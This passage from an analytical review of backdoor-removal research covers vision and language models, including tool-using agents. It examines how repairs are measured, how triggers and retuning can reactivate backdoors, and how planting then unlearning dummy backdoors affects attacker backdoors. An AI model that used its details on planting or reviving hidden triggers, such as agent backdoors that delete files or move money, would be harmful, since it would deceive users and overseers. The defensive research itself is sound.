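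The coefficient alone can't support this conclusion, because CKA doesn't measure separation. CKA subtracts the average activation over the images before making the comparison. Every image here contains the trigger, so this subtraction removes any shift that the images share. If a repair subtracted the same vector from the features of every triggered image, it could reduce the separation along the backdoor direction d to zero, and CKA would still be 1.

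The choice of clean model also makes a high coefficient more likely. The repaired model started from the backdoored model's weights, whereas the clean model was presumably trained separately, so a neuron in the same position may do something else. The repaired model should therefore resemble the backdoored model more closely than the clean model does on almost any set of neurons. Computing the coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger would show how much of the resemblance is due to the repaired model's starting weights.

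A neuron that reacts strongly to the trigger doesn't necessarily control the backdoor either, as *LLM Forensics* found for features in language models.

### Changing the trigger slightly

Altered triggers provide more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues searched for one pattern that makes the old trigger work again on a repaired model for all images. The pattern can change each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a stricter test than Abad and colleagues' search, which found a new pattern for every image. The table shows the average ASR over the seven backdoors. In one version, the attacker knows the repaired model's weights, and in the other, the attacker can only submit images and see the scores.

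| Repair | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.26% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| i-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |

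Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors exactly as strong as before, so we can learn little about dormant backdoors from much of its row. The results in the last three rows are more surprising because the original trigger had almost stopped working on those models.

But small universal patterns can fool clean models too. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models in four settings and compared the results with the averages for the repaired models.

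| Network and data set | Clean, weights known | Repaired, weights known | Clean, queries only | Repaired, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 41.37% | 53.40% |

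In the CIFAR-10 setting that produced the figures above, a ResNet-18 that had never contained a backdoor was almost as easy to fool as the repaired models. When the attacker could only query the model, the difference was about three percentage points. On TinyImageNet, the repaired models were more vulnerable than clean ones by about 31 points when the attacker knew the weights and 27 points when the attacker did not. This larger gap is fairly good evidence that part of the backdoor survives. A stricter comparison would put the clean models through the same repairs, because fine-tuning can change how easily a model is fooled.

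For most of the backdoors, models with a higher coefficient were easier to reactivate. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for the coefficient, but each correlation covers only a few repairs. i-BAU and SAU would also make small perturbations less successful even in a model without a backdoor, which could produce part of the correlation.

The paper also reports that patterns computed on some repaired models work on others. In these results, the figures for FT-SAM are identical, for every backdoor, to those for i-BAU in the main test. This looks like a copying error and needs checking.

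Later research supports a limited version of the claim. Zhu and colleagues start from the planted trigger to create their patterns, which fits the TrojAI staff's finding that poisoned models were unusually vulnerable only to patches related to a planted trigger. A repaired model may likewise remain unusually sensitive to variants of the old trigger without being unusually sensitive to other patterns.

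### Retraining on a few poisoned images

Min, Qin and colleagues developed Feature Shift Tuning in 2023 and questioned it in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024). They trained repaired models for five more passes on 1,000 images, most of them clean and a few carrying the old trigger and the attacker's label. They used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5% poisoning.

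This retuning test is based on the assumption that a model without a backdoor can't learn one from so little data. If a repaired model learns it quickly, the training must be reusing something the repair left behind. The clean models' ASR stayed low, which supports the assumption.

Retuning restored the backdoor in models given ordinary repairs, raising the average ASR to about 82% after ANP, which prunes suspicious neurons, and about 85% after Feature Shift Tuning. Models repaired with i-BAU, FT-SAM or BTI (which reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it) were also vulnerable. The results were similar across several networks, data sets and poisoning rates.

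One repair, trigger-aware unlearning with the real trigger, withstood the test. The paper calls it exact purification. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% poisoning, its average ASR over four attacks was 1.34% after the repair and 2.22% after retuning. Min and colleagues use it as a standard rather than recommend it, because it requires knowledge that a defender seldom has.

This result is compatible with Abad and colleagues' finding that other patterns still work after trigger-aware unlearning, because Min and colleagues retrained with the same trigger that exact purification had taught the model to ignore. A model can resist relearning that trigger and still misclassify images with a different pattern.

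Retuning also requires control of the model's weights, which an attacker may not have after the repair. Min and colleagues therefore tested whether small changes to triggered images could imitate the effect of retuning. The changes raised the repaired models' ASR by about 66 percentage points on average. An early version also fooled clean models, so the researchers penalized changes that fooled an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. The final changes had little effect on clean models or when applied to images without the trigger. The penalty was designed to produce some of this selectivity, but the result still shows that the repaired models respond to the trigger in a way that clean and exactly purified models do not.

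Yang and colleagues' retraining tests in 2026 showed the same weakness in vision-language models repaired by pruning.

### Why the backdoor returns quickly

To explain the difference between exact purification and the other repairs, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the repaired model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixed weights give the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) of mixtures in between. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model's share of the mixture was somewhat more than half. With exact purification, the ASR was at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%.

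They conclude that the ordinary repairs stop too soon. Suppose the backdoor fails once the weights have moved one unit from W₀. A repair that stops after two units gives a low ASR, but retuning has to move the weights back only one unit to restore the backdoor. If the repair continues to five units, the ASR is just as low, but retuning has to move them back four. The backdoor fails at t = 0.5 on the shorter path and t = 0.2 on the longer one, much as in the experiment.

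The real paths don't all run in the same direction, and t measures only the fraction of each path covered. A low ASR at t = 0.2 could mean that exact purification moved the weights further, or that it moved them in a direction that disables the backdoor sooner. The plots are consistent with distance being the cause, but don't establish it.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues used this explanation to design a repair, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), for defenders who don't have the trigger. PAM uses BTI to reconstruct triggered images, gives them correct labels and adds clean images. It then minimises

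L(f(W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖; x), y)

where L is the cross-entropy, W is the current weights, and ρ here is a step size, not the coefficient above. At each training step, PAM looks a distance ρ back towards the backdoored model, finds out how the weights at that point should change to reduce the error, and applies the same change to W.

Near the backdoored model, the trigger still causes errors, so PAM continues to push the weights away after ordinary unlearning would almost have stopped.

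The table shows ASRs before and after retuning, averaged over BadNets, Blend, SSBA and, on CIFAR-10 only, a clean-label attack. For exact purification on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the averages are recalculated from the individual attacks, because the paper's own averages before retuning are ten times too large.

| Data set and network | Poisoning | Exact purification | After retuning | PAM | After retuning | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM |
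|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5% | 1.34% | 2.22% | 2.24% | 4.55% | 94.57% | 92.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 0.83% | 3.02% | 1.41% | 3.73% | 92.03% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5% | 0.74% | 3.25% | 1.23% | 4.97% | 94.14% | 92.38% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 5% | 1.50% | 2.18% | 1.43% | 4.52% | 89.60% | 87.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.04% | 0.50% | 0.21% | 0.95% | 78.83% | 75.56% |
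| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.88% | 1.56% | 7.48% | 73.10% | 68.23% |

PAM resists retuning far better than the ordinary repairs, though not quite as well as exact purification. The paper's text reports an average ASR below 4.5% after retuning on all three data sets, but the results for TinyImageNet and three of the four CIFAR-10 models are above that figure. The two worst individual results, both for SSBA, were just over 14%. PAM also lowered clean accuracy on TinyImageNet by nearly five points, about twice as much as exact purification did.

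On CIFAR-10, the researchers used a different ρ for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. They suggest increasing ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen threshold, and they found that results changed little above 0.3. A larger ρ also made the model more resistant to retuning and kept the ASR low along more of the path to W₀. This result supports their explanation more strongly than the plots for existing repairs do, because here they changed the supposed cause themselves.

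### When a different refusal counts as a repair

A language model can fail in ways that the ASR misses, even when the trigger is unchanged and the model isn't trained further. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a chat model answer any request with a fixed apology when the prompt begins by stating the current year. They planted this backdoor and two others in separate copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

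To repair a model, they first test each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They replace the head's activation on an ordinary prompt with its average activation on triggered prompts, then measure how much more likely the planted answer becomes. They sum the average activations of the 32 most influential heads to get the backdoor vector. Subtracting it from the residual stream at a single layer lowered the ASR of the fixed apology from 100% to 4.69% in Llama and 25.00% in Qwen. Vectors made from random heads left it at 89.84% in Llama and 93.36% in Qwen.

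This vector also contains whatever the chosen heads normally output because, unlike d, it is not a difference between triggered and ordinary activations. Subtracting it could therefore damage ordinary answers.

An independent researcher repeated the experiment and obtained similar ASRs, then read the answers. The original score counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact planted sentence. "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry" therefore counted as a repair. The researcher sorted the answers to 256 new prompts into four categories:

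- Good: the answer is accurate and appropriate.
- Strange: the answer is appropriate but also contains irrelevant material or small typing errors.
- Wrong: the answer contains a false statement, misses the question or ignores part of the instruction.
- Refused: the model declines to answer or invents an excuse.

Success then means restoring good answers. In Llama, 30.47% of the answers to triggered prompts were good after the repair, compared with an expected 65.63% without the trigger. The repair therefore brought the share of good answers to 46% of its normal level, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) suggested that the repair was 95% successful. In Qwen, 20.70% of the answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 73.83% without the trigger. That is 28% of the normal level, whereas the ASR suggested 75% success.

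These figures are for the layer that gave the most good answers. For Llama this was layer 11, but the ASR was lowest at layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were the same slightly shortened apology. Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as layer 20, so a defender who chose the layer by ASR would have picked a much worse repair.

Switching off the 32 heads did even less for Llama. It had appeared to remove about 30% of the backdoor, but the figure fell to 1% under the new score because Llama had replaced most of the missing apologies with other refusals. Switching off heads also worsened both models' answers to ordinary prompts and made them start refusing some harmless requests.

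With 256 prompts, chance could move the 30.47% by about six points either way, far too little to explain the difference between 95% and 46%. The grading is less certain because a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did most of it. The researcher graded 280 answers by hand and disagreed with the model on 24. After reviewing those 24, the researcher attributed 13 to model error and 11 to human error. This is good agreement, but the same person chose the categories and settled the disagreements.

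The new score also combines two kinds of failure. A refusal suggests that the backdoor is still active, but a wrong answer may only mean that subtracting the vector damaged the model. The 46% therefore measures how useful the repaired model is, not how much of the backdoor is gone. The test covered only the fixed apology, which has many natural paraphrases. The difference might be much smaller for a backdoor that changes a news category from "World" to "Sports", one of the other two that Yu and colleagues planted.

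The main objection does not depend on the exact percentages, since a changed apology is not a normal answer. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the 2026 conference version of the work by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, still describes the vector as reducing the attack success rate to about 0%.

### How narrow most tests are

Few published repairs have been checked in these ways. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences and found that even basic measures were often missing. At AI conferences, about 65% of the defences reported the attack success rate, but only 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80% and 39%. About 5% of all the papers reported running time.

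The tests also tended to use the same few attacks and data sets. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks, and the newest of the five most common dated from 2021. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. The review is inconsistent on two other points. Its introduction says over 73% of the defences used MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while its conclusion says 73% used nothing else. It also says researchers "almost never" test attackers who know the defence, but its own count is 58%.

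The reviewers then ran about 3,000 experiments with each defence's default settings. Averaged over attacks and networks, Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of between 20.5% and 33.2% on CIFAR-100, depending on the poisoning rate. i-BAU left about 25%, and it reduced accuracy to 39.6% even on unpoisoned models. On ImageNet-1K, both repairs severely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The reviewers acknowledge that tuning the settings for each data set would probably have improved these results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack would find that difficult.

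A low ASR from a single run may also be partly luck. When the reviewers ran the defences ten times against the same BadNets attack on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them.

### What each measure can establish

Suppose a repair sets the target readout's sensitivity to d to zero and changes nothing else. The model then classifies triggered images correctly, so the ASR and recovered accuracy both look excellent. The backdoor existence coefficient is still 1 in all the earlier layers, because their activations haven't changed. Retuning would probably restore the backdoor quickly, since only the readout has to change back. This repair might be good enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, but not for one that publishes the weights for others to fine-tune.

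Recovered accuracy and the share of good answers reveal more than the attack success rate, but they also cover only the tested trigger. A high success rate for altered triggers is evidence of a surviving backdoor only to the extent that it exceeds the rate in clean models. A low rate may just mean that the search for altered triggers was too weak.

Retuning measures how easily an attacker who can train the model could restore a known backdoor. It can reveal a shallow repair, but it can't show that every trace of the backdoor is gone, because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data. The existence coefficient shows that activations still resemble those of the backdoored model, but it doesn't show that an attacker can use those activations.

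Bouger and colleagues measure how far the trigger still shifts activations in language models, which comes closer to testing whether a repair has closed the gap. But *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that some attackers train backdoors to leave little separation between triggered and clean activations. A small gap after a repair is therefore little evidence that the repair closed it, unless the gap was large beforehand.

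## Unlearning one backdoor in a language model and testing the others

A defender may know about only one of several backdoors in a model. Bouger and colleagues tested cross-backdoor transfer with their eight trigger phrases and found that removing one backdoor often stopped some of the others. If transfer proved reliable, a defender could remove an attacker's unknown backdoor by planting a backdoor and then removing it.

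### Eight backdoors and one removal at a time

The six models come from three families, each in two sizes: Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion) and Gaperon (1 and 8 billion). The eight backdoors fall into four classes of two: language (French and German), sentiment (positive and negative), fixed sentence ("bob" and "alice", after the names in the sentences) and letter case (capitals and lower case).

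After the 50 planting steps, the researchers started each removal from the same backdoored model and applied trigger-aware unlearning to a single phrase. They trained the model for 20 steps on other web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the examples and leaving the text after it unchanged. At 1,024 examples per step, the trigger appeared about 205 times. A control run used web text without triggers to check whether the backdoors would fade anyway.

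The eight removal sets differ only in their trigger phrases and web texts. All of them train the model to continue in ordinary English, so differences in transfer must come mainly from the phrase itself or from what the backdoored model did after it.

Removing backdoors barely affected Llama-3.1-8B's performance on standard tests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 62.6% with the backdoors in place and between 62.1% and 62.7% after the eight removals.

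### Which backdoors stopped together

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "bob" backdoor left the French one almost as strong as before. The control run did not lower the attack success rate (ASR) of any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the transfer. Most of the effects ran in both directions. For example, removing a language backdoor weakened the letter-case ones, and vice versa.

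The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. "alice" and "bob" still worked on nearly every text after the researchers removed a backdoor from another class, but removing "alice" or "bob" weakened some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed-sentence backdoor relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a backdoor for a general behaviour such as writing in French. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would then change components that other backdoors also use, while removing one of the others would change too few of the components that the fixed-sentence backdoor needs.

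Simpler explanations are possible. Every "bob" example in the planting data ends in the same four words, while the correct text for "continue in French" differs each time, so the model can learn the "bob" response far more firmly. A firmly learned response would survive more disturbance regardless of the mechanism behind it.

The tests also differ in strictness. The test for capitals fails if the model writes a single lower-case letter in its 25 tokens, whereas the test for "bob" succeeds if the sentence appears anywhere. The same partial weakening could therefore look like a removal on the first test and like no effect on the second. The lower-case backdoor's ASR might not reach zero even after a perfect removal, because the trigger comes in the middle of a text and an ordinary English continuation of 25 tokens may contain no capitals.

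### Comparing what two removals change

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues propose that one removal disables another backdoor when it changes the model in much the same way as that backdoor's own removal would. They measure this with the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). For the French backdoor, the calculation runs as follows:

- Take English texts that end with the French trigger, and record the output of every attention head and feed-forward part at the last token, in the backdoored model.
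- Record the same outputs after the French removal. For each component, compute the cosine distance between the old and new output (one minus their cosine similarity) and average it over the texts. The result is a list with one number per component, and it serves as the reference.
- Make the same kind of list for another removal, still using texts with the French trigger.
- Add up the absolute differences between the two lists.

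With s_ℓ(b) for the average distance that component ℓ moves during the removal of backdoor b, the measure for another removal b′ is

CASD = Σ_ℓ |s_ℓ(b′) − s_ℓ(b)|

Suppose the model has three components and the removals move them by these amounts:

| Removal | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | CASD from the French removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| German | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
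| "bob" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.1 |

In this example, the German removal resembles the French one and should suppress the French backdoor, while the "bob" removal should not. The last row shows why CASD starts high in every run. Before training, the components have not moved, so the distance equals the whole reference.

All the texts in this calculation contain the French trigger. CASD compares the changes caused by two removals. It doesn't compare a triggered text with the same text without its trigger, so it can't show whether a removal has brought triggered and clean activations closer together.

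CASD also doesn't measure the direction in which an output changes. If a component's output is (1, 0) before training, one removal could turn it into (0, 1) and another into (0, −1). The cosine distance from the original output is 1 in both cases, so the component adds nothing to CASD although the two new outputs are opposites. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that two removals with similar lists can leave a model with different activations, and they call CASD a proxy.

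### How closely CASD follows the remaining ASR

The researchers computed CASD and the ASR at successive steps of each removal and compared their rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher CASD always goes with a higher ASR. The paper gives a mean of 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the eight values in its appendix average 0.920. For the other Llama model and both Qwen models, the figures the paper calls means match the pooled correlations in the appendix, which combine the points for all backdoors. Pooling makes the relationship look stronger in the two smaller models. The last two columns of the table leave out backdoors that a model had learned only weakly, and "bob" in the Gaperon models, where its ASR never changed.

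| Model | All backdoors pooled | Average of separate backdoors | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.875 | 0.73 | 0.54, 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | 0.92 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.945 | 0.81 | 0.53, 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.904 | 0.91 | 0.78, 0.98 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.695 | 0.72 | 0.35, 0.87 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.721 | 0.70 | 0.37, 0.88 |

The correlations depend more on the choice of distance than the paper suggests. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance lowers the pooled correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725, and the separate correlations for its well-learned backdoors then range from 0.32 to 0.73.

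As CASD falls, the ASR stays high at first and then drops sharply. The removals that suppressed the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B ended with a CASD below 300, which is an average difference of about 0.28 per component across the model's 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward parts. The figure of 300 applies only to this case, because the scale of CASD varies between models and between backdoors. For "bob", the other removals never came close enough to its reference for the drop to occur.

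Bouger and colleagues interpret the drop as a threshold in the model, but part of it may come from how they generate text. At each step the model writes the highest-scoring token, so it writes the French word until the English word scores higher. Even if the gap between their scores shrinks gradually, the ASR would fall suddenly if the English word overtook the French one on most texts at about the same time.

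Some separate evidence supports a real threshold. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports the effect of undoing the poisoned changes to the feed-forward parts of consecutive layers in a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat. The backdoor survived until the changes were undone in 12 or more layers, but four to six layers were enough when the changes to attention were undone too. A backdoor with this much redundancy would survive a partial repair and then fail once the repair reached enough of its copies.

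A high correlation does not show that similar changes cause the transfer. The researchers measure activations at the last token of the trigger, just before the model writes its first new word. Once any removal has stopped the French trigger from working, the model is preparing an English word at that token, as it is after the French removal. Many components, especially late ones, will then have moved by similar amounts, so a low CASD is partly another way of observing a low ASR. The points are also not independent, since many are successive steps of the same run, and both quantities tend to fall during a run. A stronger test would use CASD from the early layers, or from the first few steps, to predict which backdoors will fail later.

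### Backdoors from pretraining

A backdoor learned in the last 50 steps of training might be unusually easy to remove. The Gaperon models allow a test of this because their developers planted French and German triggers during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors afterwards. On Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing them also affected the lower-case backdoor, and removing the lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of both language triggers. Removing a backdoor from one training stage can therefore affect a backdoor from another, although the paper describes this effect for only one of the later backdoors, the lower-case one. The critical value of CASD was higher for the two language backdoors than for those added later.

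*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the French and German backdoors are removed together. Lasnier and colleagues gave Gaperon models an English text with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then looked for heads with a similar influence when the text before the continuation was itself in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most influential heads were the same in both tests for French, and six of the ten for German, while chance would give almost no overlap. The French and German triggers also shared many heads with each other.

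If both triggers work through the heads that normally determine the output language, training that weakens one trigger's influence on those heads may also weaken the other's. But the same head can write in different directions for different languages. In the head with the most overlap, the average outputs for French and German had a cosine similarity close to zero. Deleting the direction that one trigger writes there would leave the other nearly intact, whereas changing how the head responds to unusual phrases could affect both.

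If this explanation is right, weakening the language heads might also make the model worse at ordinary French and German. The benchmarks that Bouger and colleagues ran (MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy) are in English, so they don't measure this.

Unlearning one backdoor may not affect others that produce different behaviours. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger's route through Gaperon-8B and warns that backdoors with other triggers or behaviours, or ones introduced by fine-tuning, may work quite differently. Triggered behaviour may also be easy to disrupt in ways that have little to do with a shared mechanism. *LLM Forensics* reports that, in the smallest Gaperon model, deleting selected features lowered the French trigger's success rate by at least 80 percentage points at every layer from 2 to 8, but adding a feature to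 untriggered text produced French in at most 26% of cases.

### Whether the model learns to ignore three rare words

All eight triggers consist of three rare words in the middle of an ordinary text. A model that learns to ignore "Duende Lagom Boketto" may therefore be learning more generally to ignore any three strange words. Bouger and colleagues raise this objection and accept that transfer may be weaker between triggers of different length, form or position. They chose uniform triggers so that differences in form would not confound the comparison.

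The objection also applies to the Gaperon results. Lasnier and colleagues describe the triggers from pretraining as three-word Latin sequences, which have the same general form as the later triggers but differ in language and in when the model learned them.

However, the template can't be the whole explanation, because "bob" and "alice" have triggers of the same form and survived the removal of other backdoors. Stronger evidence is that removing "bob" taught the model to ignore three rare words as often as removing German did, yet hardly affected French. The behaviour attached to the phrase must matter too, though it could do so without any common backdoor mechanism. When the model has started to write German, training corrects it towards English, which should also make French less likely, whereas correcting "MY NAME IS BOB" has little to do with the choice of language.

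The appendix includes one direct test of whether the trigger's form matters. The researchers replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis and left the French trigger as it was. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, so some transfer can occur between triggers of different forms. Bouger and colleagues think the result was weak because of the pair they chose, and suggest that a letter-case backdoor, which had interacted more strongly with French, would have been a better partner. That is reasonable, but the evidence still comes from one pair in one model, and the effect appeared in only one direction. Ten owl emojis in the middle of a sentence are also conspicuously odd, so a rule such as "ignore strange insertions" would cover both triggers.

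The researchers could settle much of this with another control, in which they insert three rare words that never had a behaviour attached to them, keep the ordinary continuation, and train for the same 20 steps. If this suppressed the French backdoor, the template would be enough to explain that case. The existing control contains no unusual phrases, so it rules out forgetting, but the model may still have learned a rule about rare words.

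Two other tests in the paper show how the strength of training affects transfer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor and averaged the ASR of the others. As the share of examples with the trigger increased, this average fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It also fell steadily as they raised the learning rate.

Both results fit the idea that removing one backdoor has to change the model by a certain amount before other backdoors fail. They fit the template explanation equally well, because more examples and a higher learning rate would also teach the model a general rule more thoroughly. A higher learning rate could also damage backdoors through ordinary forgetting, and a control run without triggers at each learning rate would show how much of the effect this explains.

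### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose two ways to use transfer as protection. A developer could plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping that this would also remove any planted by an attacker. A defender who receives a finished model could instead add new backdoors and then remove those. They compare this to vaccination.

The paper's experiments come close to this situation only in the Gaperon models, where other people had already planted the language backdoors. Removing a backdoor added later weakened the language backdoors. The Llama and Qwen models learned all eight backdoors together, from similar examples in the same 50 training steps. An attacker's backdoor would be unlikely to match a defender's so closely.

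Planting backdoors may also weaken a model. While the researchers planted the backdoors, MMLU scores fell from 60.3% to 54.0% in the smaller Qwen model and from 74.7% to 70.0% in the larger one. They attribute the drop to the further pretraining on web text. The control run started from the backdoored model, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of the backdoors. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a point, and Gaperon-8B gained almost seven.

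An earlier paper, *Backdoor Collapse* by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), also plants a backdoor and then corrects it. The defender plants two known triggers with a common response in the suspect model, then trains it to answer normally when either appears. In the paper's example, the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", makes the model begin its answers with "Aha". The defender's triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", produce "What can I say".

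After this planting, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the defender's response. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting, and it lets the second stage correct the known and unknown triggers together. To strengthen the effect, they add a loss term that pulls the final-layer features of the two known triggers together. This term brings inputs with different triggers closer to each other, not to clean inputs.

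In models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the average attack success rate over single-word, sentence and paragraph triggers fell from 95.60% to 5.88% in Mistral-7B, from about 95% to 2.92% in Llama-3-8B and from 99.33% to 4.42% in Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning on clean data left the rates at 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58%, respectively. Clean accuracy hardly changed. These are strong results, and the range of trigger lengths makes it less likely that the models only learned a rule about one exact template. But the models mainly choose between "positive" and "negative", so there were few responses to overwrite.

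In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make chat models answer harmful requests. They assumed that the defender knows the attacker's aim but not the trigger. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with the same effect, using 200 examples that contain the word "BadMagic", and then trains the model on 200 more examples to refuse harmful requests containing that word. The unknown trigger was a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The method substantially reduced the attack success rate in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

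Iwahana and colleagues compared the backdoor directions of different triggers, which CASD does not do. They computed a direction for each trigger and then the cosine similarity between pairs of directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles. It reached 0.6 to 0.8 between a made-up word and a style or sentence structure.

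A Shakespearean style has no rare phrase for a model to ignore, so a shared template explains this similarity poorly. Shared behaviour explains it better, since all the triggers make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Iwahana and colleagues accept that similar outputs may account for some of the alignment. Training the model to refuse harmful requests could also lower the ASR by strengthening refusals in general, even if the two backdoors don't share a mechanism.

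### A later test with tool-using agents

The closest follow-up so far is *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen3-8B as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as files, email and a bank account. In each of 115 experiments, the researchers planted the attacker's backdoor, then a defensive one with a different trigger and behaviour, and checked what had happened to the first. The triggers were place names, a range of network addresses, the language of a request and a formal style. The behaviours included deleting a file and transferring money.

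Planting the defensive backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In 19 cases the original trigger now set off the defender's behaviour instead, in 10 the original backdoor partly survived, and in 15 it survived completely. These 44 cases would make up the remaining 44% if there were 100 experiments, but the paper reports 115, so its totals do not quite agree. The 19 cases resemble the overwriting that Lin and colleagues describe. They also show a risk of the method, since a defender who stopped after planting would have given the attacker's trigger a new effect.

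Huang and colleagues then unlearned the defensive backdoor in 40 runs. When they trained the agent to carry out the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to mention the trigger and decline the harmful action, the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18. Unlearning can account for only part of this result, because planting the defensive backdoor had already erased many of the original ones. Some of the erasure may also come simply from further fine-tuning.

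The original behaviour survived the planting completely only when the two triggers were of different types, never when they were of the same type, such as two place names. This supports the worry about shared templates, but the similarity between triggers of the same type was partly built into the training data. Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to write a certain phrase when it detected a trigger, and triggers of the same type had the same phrase.

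In another experiment, closer to the design of Bouger and colleagues, the researchers planted two to four backdoors together, unlearned one directly, and tested the rest. Their ASR fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases (87%). Unlearning the network-address trigger weakened the other backdoors least. Planting a new backdoor on top erased 28 of 78 backdoors that had been planted together (about 36%), compared with about 56% of single backdoors, so an attacker could gain some protection by planting several.

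The agents could still detect triggers that no longer had their effect. Agents trained to mention the trigger and decline still produced the phrase for the defensive trigger every time, although they no longer took the harmful action. In a separate example, Huang and colleagues estimated which words the activations at each layer made more likely. After the repair, the attacker's trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but words connected with it remained among the ten strongest in some of the middle layers. This single example does not measure separation, but it suggests that unlearning can break the link between a trigger and its behaviour without making the network represent triggered and clean inputs the same way.

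### What a defender would have to get right

These methods do not require the attacker's trigger, whereas NEEDLE, the repair by Kim and colleagues, does. The defender must choose a trigger and a behaviour to plant, and the results depend on that choice. Iwahana and colleagues found that planting a behaviour similar to the attacker's helped, and Huang and colleagues found the same for triggers. A defender who knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the behaviour could plant several different backdoors, but each requires more training and adds another behaviour that the defender must then remove completely.

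Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, plants its backdoors only in copies of the model, so it does not risk leaving a new backdoor behind. However, it still depends on similar examples. In the paper's illustration, the attacker's trigger produces "You are stupid!" and the defender's triggers produce "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". Kim and colleagues tested a wider set of behaviours, and on average more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded after BD-VAX.

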